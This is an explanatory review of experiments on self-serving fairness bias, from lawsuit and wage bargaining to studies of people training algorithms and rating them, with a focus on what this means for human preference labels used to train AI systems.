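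A correlation between bias and failure to settle could have another cause, since stubborn people might both exaggerate their case and refuse to compromise. The same four researchers therefore varied the bias itself in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by changing when people learned their roles. Some pairs learned them before reading the case. Others read the case, guessed the award and judged what settlement would be fair, and learned their roles only just before negotiating. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. The gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses of the award averaged about $18,600 in the first group and $6,900 in the second. The second figure can only be chance, because nobody in that group knew their side when they guessed, and it shows how imprecise such averages are in a small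 sample.

A later sample produced a similar bias. Babcock and colleagues (1997) ran the case with 98 business students in 49 pairs, all of whom knew their roles from the start. In the 26 pairs that received no special instructions, plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' by $21,783 on average, about 70% of the actual award, and 35% of these pairs failed to settle. (The remaining pairs first listed weaknesses in their own case, and they showed much less bias.)

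Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, pairs who knew their roles before reading the case settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call the replication successful, because the result pointed in the same direction and because self-serving weighting of the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect of knowing one's role. That verdict is generous given the settlement rates, but for preference labels those rates matter less than the fairness judgments that precede them, since raters don't bargain.

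The replication also points to a different mechanism than the salary experiment did. Thompson and Loewenstein found biased memory and no bias in weighting, whereas Hippel and Hoeppner found that weighting explained the result. The difference may come from what participants were asked to rate. Thompson and Loewenstein's participants rated only the facts they had recalled, so their ratings couldn't show whether they underrated the arguments they had forgotten. In the motorcycle case, participants rated a fixed list of 16 arguments, eight for each side. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise conclude from their own studies that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

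Raters can usually see both outputs while they judge. If the bias worked mainly through memory, it would have little effect when the text is short and on the screen, but biased weighting can affect judgments of texts of any length.

### Unions, school boards and their comparisons

Students who play a role for an hour might behave differently from people who do the job. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein studied real contract negotiations in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards often justify their offers by what "comparable" districts pay. They surveyed union heads and school board presidents by letter, as Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* recounts, and combined the answers with records of salaries and strikes. The districts that unions listed as comparable paid higher salaries than those the boards listed. Strikes were also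 more common where the two lists differed more in pay.

"Comparable" is as vague as "fairer". A district can resemble another in size, wealth, location or exam results, so each side can defend its list of comparable districts without saying anything false. This study is perhaps the closest, among those on fairness between people, to the situation of a rater who applies a vague instruction in a matter that affects her working life.

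The evidence from teacher contract negotiations is also the hardest to interpret. Autor notes that the negotiators may have answered strategically, that a third factor may explain both the lists and the strikes, and that nobody assigned the roles at random. A union leader who expects the board to see her list has a reason to include well-paid districts, whatever she believes. People who take a job with a union may also have thought teachers were underpaid before they took it.

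### What a random role proves

Random assignment, as in the role-swap test, removes the last of these doubts. Participants in the motorcycle case also read the same pages, so different evidence can't explain their disagreement.

If plaintiffs name $40,000 and defendants name $20,000, the gap alone doesn't show which side's judgment is distorted, or whether both are. Comparing them with an uninvolved group can help. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to argue for the petitioner, argue for the respondent or sit as justices in a mock Supreme Court case. More than half of the petitioner's advocates predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the respondent's advocates, and the justices fell in between. Both sets of advocates had apparently shifted away from the uninvolved view after spending 40 minutes or less on the case.

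Surprisingly, the gap in Spamann's classes was wider when students received their role half an hour before the argument than when they received it five days earlier, before they had started reading the relevant law. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that reading the material before having a side protects people from the bias. The 1995 experiment couldn't test that idea directly, because its late-role participants gave their judgments before they had any role. A person who reads neutrally may still change their mind as soon as they acquire a stake and have to judge again.

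Besides having a stake in the outcome, an advocate has to find arguments for one side and present them in public, and that work could shift their opinion even if they gained nothing by winning. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues that removed some of this pressure. Participants learned that a judge had already decided the case, and they expected to help draft the judge's opinion, but their assigned side still biased their own verdicts. It is still hard to say how much of the bias in the lawsuit experiments comes from money, advocacy or loyalty to a side. A rater has no client to argue for, so any part that comes from advocacy would not apply to her.

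### Whether people believe their own judgments

A participant who names a self-serving settlement as fair might be bluffing. Researchers have tried several ways to rule this out, and the simplest is to keep answers private, which removes the tactical reason to lie. Thompson and Loewenstein hid students' answers from the other side, and the students could not use them to improve their grades. Gächter and Riedl privately asked bargainers what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Even in private, a participant may still want to look consistent to the experimenter or to herself.

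Paying participants for accurate predictions gives stronger evidence of what they believe, because a participant who bluffs gives up the bonus. Plaintiffs in the motorcycle case still guessed far higher than defendants, although the guess had no effect on the negotiation. The bonus was only a dollar, but the whole negotiation was over ten dollars. The inflated guesses are therefore good evidence that participants had deceived themselves, and possibly each other.

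The bonus rewarded accurate predictions, not fairness judgments, which have no correct answer. Bias in the two may respond differently to correction. Stark and Milyavsky assigned 468 students at twelve American law schools to represent the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case. Prompts meant to correct bias reduced it in the students' predictions of the judge's decision, but it persisted in their judgments of a fair settlement. Perhaps people give up an optimistic forecast more readily than a moral claim because a forecast can turn out wrong. If so, experiments that pay for accurate forecasts provide less evidence than they seem to about how persistent self-serving fairness judgments are.

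Konow (2000) tested for self-deception in another way. Pairs of participants earned money by doing a simple task, and then either one member of the pair or an outsider on a fixed payment divided the joint earnings. The outsiders mostly followed a principle close to the liberal egalitarian one, which ignores luck in the rate of pay. Participants who divided the earnings themselves took more than the outsiders would have given them.

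That alone could be plain selfishness. But some of the participants who had first divided for themselves then divided money between two strangers, and their decisions still leaned towards the rule that had favoured them. They gained nothing from the rule this time, so anyone who had only pretended to believe in it could have dropped it. The bias had therefore probably changed what they thought was fair, though they may instead have wanted to avoid contradicting themselves. For rating work, the result implies that a stake in one task could affect a person's labels in later tasks where they have none.

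Participants also failed to recognise the bias in themselves. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues summarise, telling disputants about self-serving bias changed neither its size nor the settlement rate. Those who were told expected their opponent to show the bias but seemed to think they were immune. This suggests that they sincerely held their biased views rather than lying about what they thought was fair.

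### Whether ambiguity enlarges the bias

In the simple model of reading choice, a vague criterion makes self-persuasion easier. Several experiments vary how easy it is, but none changes the wording of a fairness instruction while holding the case constant.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), whose work Thompson and Loewenstein review, had two people divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning that person's prize. With nothing else to consider, 50 tickets each is the obvious split. But when one player's prize was $20, the other's was $5 and both players knew it, there was also a case for giving the $5 player 80 tickets, which makes expected winnings equal at $4 each. The $20 player then argued for 50–50 and the $5 player for 80–20, and more pairs failed to agree than when the $5 player knew only their own prize. Having a second defensible split was enough to create disagreement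 between people who would otherwise probably have settled on 50–50. However, they were bargaining openly, so their arguments may have been tactics.

Thompson and Loewenstein's salary experiment measured private judgments of fairness. They gave half of the pairs a page of background on the dispute, with some events favouring the teachers and others favouring the board. A separate group of 28 people had judged the page neutral overall. Teachers who read it considered $25,273 fair, compared with $25,122 among teachers who did not, while the board's figure did not change significantly. Only 22% of pairs with the background settled on the midpoint of $25,000, compared with 43% of those without it.

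More balanced information thus made one side's judgment more self-serving. This only partly supports the theory, because the board members hardly reacted and the extra information did not lengthen strikes. The theory did less well with a second kind of complexity, unequal strike costs. Thompson and Loewenstein expected the sides to agree most when a strike cost both the same, but the gap was $217 in that condition and only $164 when strikes cost the teachers more. The word "fair" was equally vague in every condition, but the supply of arguments varied, and a long prompt might supply a rater with arguments in the same way.

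Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Ambiguity in Other-Regarding Behavior*, varied ambiguity more cleanly. Participants chose between a fair division and an unfair one that paid them more and left the other person with a lottery. The lottery had either a known 50% chance of paying out or unclear odds. People usually dislike unclear odds when their own money is involved, but participants chose the unfair division more often when the other person's odds were unclear, apparently because they could be optimistic about that person's chances. The effect weakened when participants had first dealt with unclear odds in a setting where optimism could not serve as an excuse. The ambiguity concerned a fact, what the other person would receive, so extending the result to an ambiguous principle is an inference.

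Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido (2012), in *Self-Interest and Fairness*, come closer to testing how people choose a principle. Participants earned money at different rates for answering questions correctly, and one member of each pair then divided the pair's total. The total could be divided by correct answers or by the money each person had brought in, much as the bonus could be divided by hours or by output. People tended to follow the principle that gave them more, which favored money for better-paid participants and correct answers for worse-paid ones. But because the study measured what people took, it is difficult to tell whether they sincerely changed their principle or used it as a convenient excuse.

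Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, gave participants a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for another person, and $5 each. About three-quarters chose $5 each. In a second version, participants still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves but couldn't see what the other person would get. A coin toss had decided whether the $6 option left the other person with $1 or $5, and participants could find out with one free click. 44% never clicked. When the $6 option did leave the other person with $1, fewer than four in ten chose the fair option. Many of the fair choices in the first version were evidently motivated by a wish not to see oneself as unfair, and in the second version participants could avoid that by not clicking.

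Later studies confirm the pattern, but with a smaller effect. In the meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined the decisions of 6,531 participants in such experiments. They found that 40% avoided the information, close to the original result. Altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with full information, less than half the drop Dana and colleagues observed. Grossman (2014) found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose ignorance than when it was the default.

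Researchers are still working out when the effect appears. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) describes a plan to offer the hidden-payoff choice to language models and, in an addition made this year, to people recruited online. The experiment with people will compare the original payoffs with a version in which fairness costs more and another in which selfishness does more harm. The entry contains no results yet.

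The findings on wiggle room also have limited relevance to labels. Dana and colleagues' participants avoided learning a fact about consequences, whereas a rater who compares two proposals for the bonus can read both. The nearest equivalent is a rater who doesn't look up what a recommended policy would do to the other side. She may not have time to, and an interface that leaves such facts one click away would make it easy to choose the convenient answer without checking.

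### How far the bias varies

Most of these experiments used American students, while companies recruit raters in many countries. *Culture and Egocentric Perceptions of Fairness in Conflict and Negotiation* reports four studies, including a free-recall task and a laboratory experiment, in which the bias was weaker in Japan than in the United States. The proposed reason is that people in more collectivist cultures gain less from seeing themselves as better than others. A developer can't assume that a bias measured in Pittsburgh or Chicago will be as large among raters recruited elsewhere.

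Treatment by the other party also affects the bias. In *Effects of Interactional Justice on Egocentric Bias in Resource Allocation Decisions*, negotiators who were treated politely and respectfully showed a smaller bias, settled sooner and reached fewer stalemates. Students whose teachers treated them well were more willing to accept higher tuition fees and less willing to cut the teachers' pay. These results suggest that a labelling company's treatment of its raters might affect their answers about, say, contract workers' wages, but this is an open question.

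A related finding has failed to replicate. Since the 1990s, economists had believed that people who earn the right to propose a division keep more for themselves than people who get that right at random. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments with more than 1,250 participants, none of which reproduced the effect. The experiments tested offers, not judgments of fairness, so the failure doesn't count directly against self-serving bias. Still, a familiar result about fairness and self-interest can rest on small early samples, and the motorcycle experiments are small by current standards.

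### From a fair amount to a preference label

Participants in these studies mostly named an amount, whereas a rater picks one of two answers. A bias that would shift an amount changes a label only if it is large enough to reverse which answer the rater prefers.

The salary experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the bias. Before negotiation, the salaries that teachers considered fair averaged $25,250, with a standard deviation of $323, while those that board members considered fair averaged $24,895, with a standard deviation of $270. If each group's judgments follow a bell curve and each person prefers the proposal nearer to the salary they consider fair, about 78% of teachers and 35% of board members would choose $25,100 over $24,900. About 98% of teachers and 86% of board members would choose $24,700 over $24,500.

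| Proposals compared | Teachers who would pick the higher | Board members who would pick the higher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24,900 and $25,100 | 78% | 35% | 43 points |
| $24,500 and $24,700 | 98% | 86% | 12 points |

The same bias thus has a large effect on labels when the two proposals lie on either side of the disputed middle, and a small effect when both sides agree which proposal is closer to fair. A dataset of mostly obvious comparisons would therefore hide the bias. For the closer pair, participants would pick their own side's proposal about 71% of the time on average. This is somewhat below the 80% assumed in the bonus calculations, but it suggests the assumption was not absurd, at least for people with a direct stake.

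Most raters have much less at stake than the students, whose grades or cash depended on the settlement and who were about to face an opponent. A paid rater usually judges for a few minutes and never meets the other side. These differences should all weaken the bias, but an older study suggests that it would not vanish. Hastorf and Cantril (1954) showed students from Princeton and Dartmouth a film of a rough football game between their universities and asked them to note rule violations. Princeton's students saw the Dartmouth team commit more than twice as many as their own, while Dartmouth's students saw about the same number on each side. Loyalty was enough to bias the count even though nobody stood to earn anything from it. However, the students had chosen their universities rather than being randomly assigned a side.

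In another respect, raters are worse placed than the participants. The 1995 researchers could withhold a participant's role until after she had read the case, but a rater who works long hours knows this about herself before she opens the first prompt about pay by hours. On questions that touch her occupation, politics or group, she is therefore always in the condition that produced more bias. Negotiators also heard the other side's offers, and in the salary experiment the two sides' views of fairness were closer after bargaining than before, whereas a rater working alone submits her initial judgment without any such correction.

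## Experiments in which people's choices train an algorithm

The negotiators in those experiments faced another person who could object to a one-sided claim, whereas a rater's labels go into a training set and can affect other people only later, through an algorithm. Three research teams have studied how people behave when they know that an algorithm will learn from their choices or carry out their instructions. The participants mostly handled small sums of money, and the results are better evidence of how they behaved than of what they thought was fair.

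### Refusing money to train a fairer AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, yet people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the game to test whether people respond differently when an AI is learning from them.

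In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online each responded to 24 offers to split $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people, and the responder's share ranged from $1 to $6. Treiman and colleagues classed shares of $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI, which they would encounter in a follow-up session within a few weeks. A webcam icon reminded these participants of the training in every round. The other 103 participants were told nothing about training an AI.

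The trainers rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did. The difference was roughly a third of a standard deviation, estimated from the test statistics. Both groups accepted fair offers at about the same rate, and whether a person or an AI had made the offer made no detectable difference.

Trainers who cared only about money and trainers who cared only about fairness both had reason to reject unfair offers. Participants received a bonus of 5% of what they earned in one randomly drawn round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was drawn. Rejecting every unfair offer would cost about 5 cents on average, since unfair offers made up half of the rounds and averaged $2. In the follow-up session, the bonus would be 15%. If the AI learned to propose more generous splits, each extra dollar it offered would add 15 cents to the trainer's bonus when one of its rounds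 was drawn.

To separate the two motives, the second experiment had 127 participants train an AI they expected to face themselves and 107 train one they knew only other people would face. A control group of 101 did not train an AI. Both groups of trainers rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other. People were evidently willing to give up money for a fairer AI even when they did not expect to profit from it themselves.

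Compared with the control group, trainers in the second experiment also accepted fewer offers of $4, which the researchers had classed as fair, but about as many offers of $5 and $6. Greed alone doesn't explain this well, because a trainer who wanted as much as possible from the AI had some reason to reject $5 too. The trainers seem more likely to have been trying to teach the AI to split the money equally.

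Trainers may still have been motivated by a broader self-interest. Treiman and colleagues point out that people who trained the AI for others may have hoped that others would do the same for them. A more generous AI proposer would also have helped responders, who were in the same position as the trainers, and no human proposer would have lost anything. Trainers did not have to choose between a fair AI and one that favoured their own side.

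The researchers also didn't specify how the AI would learn. Trainers who imagined an AI that tries to maximise its own share had a practical reason to punish low offers, while those who imagined an AI that copies people's sense of fairness had a reason to show it that sense as clearly as possible. The data can't show which of these reasons trainers acted on.

### Whether trainers think ahead

A year later, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Across the five studies, people changed their responses to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from it themselves.

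Participants could return to play a second session, knowing that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session kept up their changed behaviour, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit. Konow similarly found that people went on to divide strangers' money by the rule that had favoured them.

A habit doesn't require much thought about consequences, and Kool doubts that the participants gave them much. The participants did not explain their motives, and he told the university that they may simply have followed a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers, without really considering what the AI would do later.

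Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this by changing the AI's role. In three experiments, participants again responded to offers, but some trained an AI *responder*, which would later receive proposals from them or from other participants. Those who would later make proposals to the AI could earn money immediately by accepting unfair offers, and would also teach it to accept low offers from them later. Participants still rejected unfair offers.

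Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation when they trained the AI. The result is strong evidence that most trainers weren't calculating their own financial advantage, but weaker evidence that they acted without thinking. Someone who had thought carefully and wanted an AI that rejects unfair offers would have made the same choices.

Another possible explanation, more relevant to self-serving bias, is that the role people hold now may influence what seems fair to them more than a role they expect to hold. The participants were responders at the time and would be proposers only later, if at all. If so, a rater who works long hours might favour pay by hours even if she plans to change jobs.

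Trainers who act more fairly than usual create a problem for developers similar to strategic misreporting, though their motive is kinder. Someone who would ordinarily accept $3 but refuses it because an AI is learning supplies data that don't match her normal behaviour. Whether this makes the data worse depends on what the developer wants them for. A developer trying to predict which offers people accept would learn the wrong threshold, but one trying to learn what people consider fair might get a clearer answer than usual. Trainers can also have hostile motives. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

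### Training an algorithm from the stronger position

The trainers in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) stood to gain from unfairness, whereas responders in the ultimatum game are harmed by it. The trainers played the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say.

The participants, mostly students in Frankfurt, took part online in 2020:

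1. Everyone completed five tedious tasks to earn a stake of 1,200 points (€12).
2. The researchers paired the participants and randomly made one member of each pair the dictator.
3. The dictator made 30 choices between two divisions. One option always gave the dictator at least as much as the other did, and the researchers called it the selfish option.
4. An algorithm then predicted which option the dictator would choose in a 31st case, and its prediction determined the payment for that case.

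Half of each participant's earnings from the game came from the 31st case, and the other half came from one randomly drawn choice among the first 30. The algorithm was a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Dictators knew from the start that the algorithm would learn from their choices.

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used the method to test whether trainers care about the people the algorithm later affects. Dictators who knew that their choices would affect future participants' payments were more generous, but only when the algorithm's future choices could also leave them worse off. Telling them about the effect on others was not enough to change their behaviour, and neither was paying them an amount equal to half of what the future dictator earned, which let them profit a second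 time from selfish training.

In the ultimatum games, people trained the AI to be fair even if only strangers would meet it. The dictators, by contrast, became more generous only when they were personally at risk. Because generosity then also protected them, they could have acted from principle or from self-interest, like the trainers in the first ultimatum experiment.

The study of diffused pivotality asked what happens when a trainer is only one of many. ("Pivotality" means how much a person's own choices determine the outcome.) The researchers varied whose data the algorithm used, with the following results for games in which one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the receiver:

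| Who trained the algorithm | Dictators | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone | 34 | 66% |
| The dictator alone, for a different pair | 30 | 69% |
| The dictator and one other person | 34 | 80% |
| The dictator and 99 other people | 29 | 80% |

Sharing the training with just one other person had about the same effect as sharing it with 99. Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much weight dictators gave to the other person's money. In their model, a dictator who is ahead maximises

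(1 − β) · (own payoff) + β · (receiver's payoff)

so a larger β means more generosity. The estimate was 0.39 for sole trainers and 0.25 for dictators who trained the algorithm with 99 others. A dictator who is ahead will give up at most β/(1 − β) euros to give the receiver one more euro. By that measure, the typical sole trainer would pay up to 65 cents, and the typical member of a large pool only 34 cents.

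The drop may have occurred because a dictator in a pool has little influence on her own later payment and compensates by taking more now, or because she feels less responsible for what the algorithm does to others. The condition in which the dictator trained the algorithm for a different pair separates these explanations, because it removes her influence on her own payment but not her responsibility. Dictators in this condition behaved almost the same as those who trained the algorithm for themselves, so Klockmann and colleagues concluded that diluted responsibility caused the selfishness.

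The samples are too small to estimate these differences precisely. Based on the reported standard errors, the true difference between sole trainers and members of the large pool could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 percentage points. The 2.5-point difference between dictators who trained for themselves and those who trained for another pair is even less certain, and the data are consistent with a true difference of ten points. The researchers also found weaker statistical support for the pooling effect when they controlled for age, gender and field of study.

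Another result fits the responsibility explanation. Dictators who expected other dictators to have trained the algorithm selfishly also chose selfishly more often, though this link was not significant in the large pool. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people who are not pivotal don't need to believe that others are selfish to justify their own behaviour. The link could also arise because selfish people assume that others are like them. The smallest group had 29 dictators, so the lack of a significant link in the large pool could be due to chance.

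### Diluted responsibility in rater datasets

Most preference datasets resemble the pooled conditions. If OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors had shared the InstructGPT comparisons equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of them. The Frankfurt results suggest that a small team would not solve the problem, because dictators became more selfish when even one other person contributed.

Pooling the data did not average out the selfishness, because everyone who supplied data had the same role. The receivers, who made up half of the people affected by the algorithm, supplied none. An abstract for the same working paper, under the title *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Pivotality*, reports that diluted responsibility led to algorithms that favoured selfish decisions.

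Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on choices like these would score the selfish option 0.66 higher than the generous one if people chose it 66% of the time, and 1.39 higher if they chose it 80% of the time. Diluted responsibility would therefore about double the gap, before any further training amplified it.

However, raters may react less strongly to a larger pool of trainers than the dictators did. A selfish choice in Frankfurt paid the dictator directly, whatever the algorithm learned from it. Adding 99 other trainers did not change that payment, but it removed most of the dictator's responsibility for the algorithm's decision. A paid rater usually gains from a biased label only through the trained system, so a larger pool reduces her potential gain as well as her responsibility. In the model of reading choice, both π (the gain) and *c* (the cost of stretching the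 criterion) would fall, so she might choose the same reading as before.

A rater in a large pool still gets the same benefits from the label itself, such as the satisfaction of siding with her own group or the time saved by not thinking hard. If the Frankfurt result applies here, raters who feel unimportant would give in to both temptations more easily. Of the two, only group loyalty would tilt the labels, and only if most of the pool shared the same loyalty.

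Klockmann and colleagues recommend that companies remind employees that every decision matters ethically, even when an algorithm combines it with many others. A reminder would be easy to add to rating instructions, but they did not test one. They also describe a dilemma in having the public help train AI. Involving more people makes the process more democratic, but each person may then behave less generously.

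### Honesty under precise and vague instructions

The dictators knew exactly what each choice paid, so they had no vague instruction to use as an excuse. In experiments published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) varied how precisely people had to tell a machine what to do.

Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people from the United States to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

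| How the participant determined the reports | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | every report matched the roll | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | the rules reported every roll as it was | about 75% |
| Chose one of three datasets to train the program | the dataset with accurate reports | about 50% |
| Set a seven-step dial | the "maximize accuracy" end | about 15% |

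The other end of the dial was labeled "maximize profit". Participants who wrote rules had to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six when the roll was a two, while those who used the dial could ask for profit and leave the method to the program.

In a second study with 801 people, those assigned to a program could choose whether to use it or to report the rolls themselves. About half used the program, and their honesty followed almost exactly the same pattern as in the first study, so the low figures there were not just a reaction to being made to delegate.

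Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability, since a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. People use similar moral wiggle room when they avoid learning how their choice affects someone else. Plausible deniability doesn't explain everything, because even people who wrote explicit rules cheated far more often than those who reported for themselves, a result the researchers had not expected.

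The way the researchers counted honesty may exaggerate the differences. A participant who set the dial one step away from full accuracy counted as a partial cheater. Someone choosing at random would have counted as honest one time in seven with the dial, but one time in three with the three datasets. The main findings held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead, and participants who used the dial or the datasets were also more likely to ask for the maximum. Still, some people may have taken a dial labelled "maximize profit" as permission to use it.

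A setting's label seems to matter. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis describes follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann in which people were less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". Explaining how the system worked did not reduce misuse. In the model of reading choice, an explicit label raises *c*, because it makes the convenient choice harder to excuse.

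These experiments only partly match the case of vague fairness criteria, because the norm in them was honesty, and everyone knew that this meant reporting the actual roll. A participant who rolled a two could hardly believe that it was a six, but a rater who prefers the hours split can believe that it is fairer. The vague part of the experiments was the participant's instruction to the machine. With preference labels, the developer gives the rater a vague instruction, and the rater responds with a precise label.

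The training-data condition comes closest to a rater's work because participants chose the examples a program would learn from. Each dataset showed ten rolls but only five of the reports, to recreate some of the uncertainty of training a machine on data nobody has fully inspected. In a separate check, people mostly predicted correctly how a program trained on each dataset would behave. Half of the participants chose accurate data even though they would have earned more by choosing either of the other two datasets.

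In a later study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human or machine agent, and then to say whether they had asked for honesty, partial cheating or full cheating. The writers classed 25% of their instructions as requests to cheat. Independent human raters classed 40% that way, mostly because they saw more partial cheating. Self-serving bias could explain the gap, since people may not want to call their own instructions dishonest. But GPT-4 classed 26% as requests to cheat, so the human raters may instead have been too suspicious.

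Participants asked for cheating about as often in written instructions as when they set explicit rules, and far less often than when they used the dial. The researchers detected no increase in dishonesty when participants wrote for a machine instead of a person. There was a small difference in a second task, in which under-reporting income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Participants meant machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%. The form of the instruction therefore seems to have mattered much more than whether a person or a machine received it.

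### Why some people gave up money and others took it

Differences in the amounts at stake don't explain the results well. Treiman and colleagues suspect that people might stop paying for fairness if the rewards were larger, because people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake. But the participants who set the dial to profit could gain at most 25 cents.

The participants' positions probably explain more. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up only $2 to punish someone else's unfairness. A dictator who chooses the generous option gives up an advantage that nobody else can take away. People on the losing side of an unequal split objected to it, and people on the winning side often accepted it, which matches the differences between roles in the wage and lawsuit experiments. But these were different people playing different games, and none of the teams swapped roles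 to test whether the same person, assigned to propose instead of respond, would still train an AI to offer half.

The studies also make different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared trainers with people who trained nothing, so they could show that knowing about the training made people reject more unfair offers. Klockmann and colleagues told every dictator about the training, so they could show that pooled trainers were more selfish than sole trainers, but not how either group would have behaved without an algorithm. Both findings could be true. People might act more fairly when they feel responsible for what an AI learns, and lose that extra fairness when many others share the responsibility. Testing this would require an ultimatum-game experiment that also varies the number of trainers.

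Both teams found that people behaved much the same whether the algorithm would later affect them or others. In the ultimatum game, the AI would meet either the participants or other people, and in the dictator game, the algorithm would decide for either the dictator's own pair or another. Ensuring that raters gain nothing from the finished system may therefore change their labels less than a developer expects. The intergenerational experiment is an exception, since dictators became more generous when the algorithm might harm them personally.

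### Choices about money and judgments about text

None of these experiments tested pairwise judgments of text under precise and vague fairness criteria. The dictators in the Frankfurt experiment chose between two options, as raters do, but the options were payments, and the instructions didn't ask which was fairer. Their selfish choices, like those of the Norwegian students, don't show what they thought was fair.

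The ultimatum game also allows few competing interpretations of fairness. Responders had done nothing to earn the $10, so neither hours nor output could justify an unequal share, and an equal split was the obvious standard. When people work for the money, as in the bonus example, a trainer who wants the AI to be fair still has to decide what fairness means.

Treiman and colleagues give the example of a system that allocates donor kidneys. People disagree about how much weight it should give to a patient's age, the urgency of the case and the time spent waiting. An older patient who has waited for years might give up money to make such a system fair, as the responders did, and sincerely train it to put waiting time first.

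## How people rate algorithms that affect them

A patient who helps train a kidney-allocation system may later learn that it has put someone else ahead of him. If he is then asked whether the system is fair, he may answer differently than he did as its trainer. Researchers have studied such situations by asking people to rate an algorithm after it has supposedly made a decision about them. The ratings depend strongly on outcome favourability, meaning whether the decision went the way the participant wanted. Unlike in preference labelling, participants usually rate one algorithm on a scale instead of comparing two outputs. But the researchers seldom define "fair", so participants have to decide what it means, as a rater with vague criteria would.

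### A random pass or fail

The clearest experiment used people who do much the same work as raters. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited 590 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They told the workers that the platform was trying out an algorithm for awarding its Masters qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. The experiment went as follows:

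1. Participants read how the organisation had built the algorithm and how often it made errors for people of each gender, age group and race. They had to pass a quiz on this before going on.
2. They said whether they expected to pass or fail.
3. They entered their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could evaluate their past work, and learned their result.
4. They rated six statements on a seven-point scale, such as "the process described is fair".

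Wang and colleagues actually passed or failed people at random, without using an algorithm to evaluate their work. Of the 579 people whose answers they kept, 292 had passed and 287 had failed. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have deserved the qualification equally often. Like a role swap, random assignment changes what people stand to gain while the case stays the same.

The researchers also varied the error rates. Some participants saw rates between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group. Others saw an algorithm that made errors for 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, and for 0.7% of white workers but at least 5.8% of workers in every other racial group.

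Failing lowered the fairness rating by 1.03 points on average, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40 points. A personal setback therefore lowered the rating more than two and a half times as much as a strong bias against whole groups. That ratio would probably change with other error rates, since Wang and colleagues tested only one unequal set. They also didn't say whether an "error" meant wrongly passing someone or wrongly failing them, which matters a lot to the person affected.

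How the organisation had developed the algorithm had little effect on participants' ratings. Participants read different descriptions of who had built it (the organisation's own computer scientists or an outside company), whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, whether its details were public, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. Together, these differences explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

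### Other reasons to mark the algorithm down

A worker who fails may have a legitimate reason to think less of the algorithm. If she knows her work is good, the result is evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes, and one of the six statements was about that. But everyone had already read the error rates, and one more mistake is weak evidence against an algorithm already known to get about 6% of cases wrong.

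The effect also appeared among the 153 participants who had expected to fail. Those who failed rated the algorithm as less fair than those who passed did. Some participants had probably predicted failure because they already distrusted the algorithm. One woman who had seen the unequal error rates wrote that being female and over 54 put her at two disadvantages.

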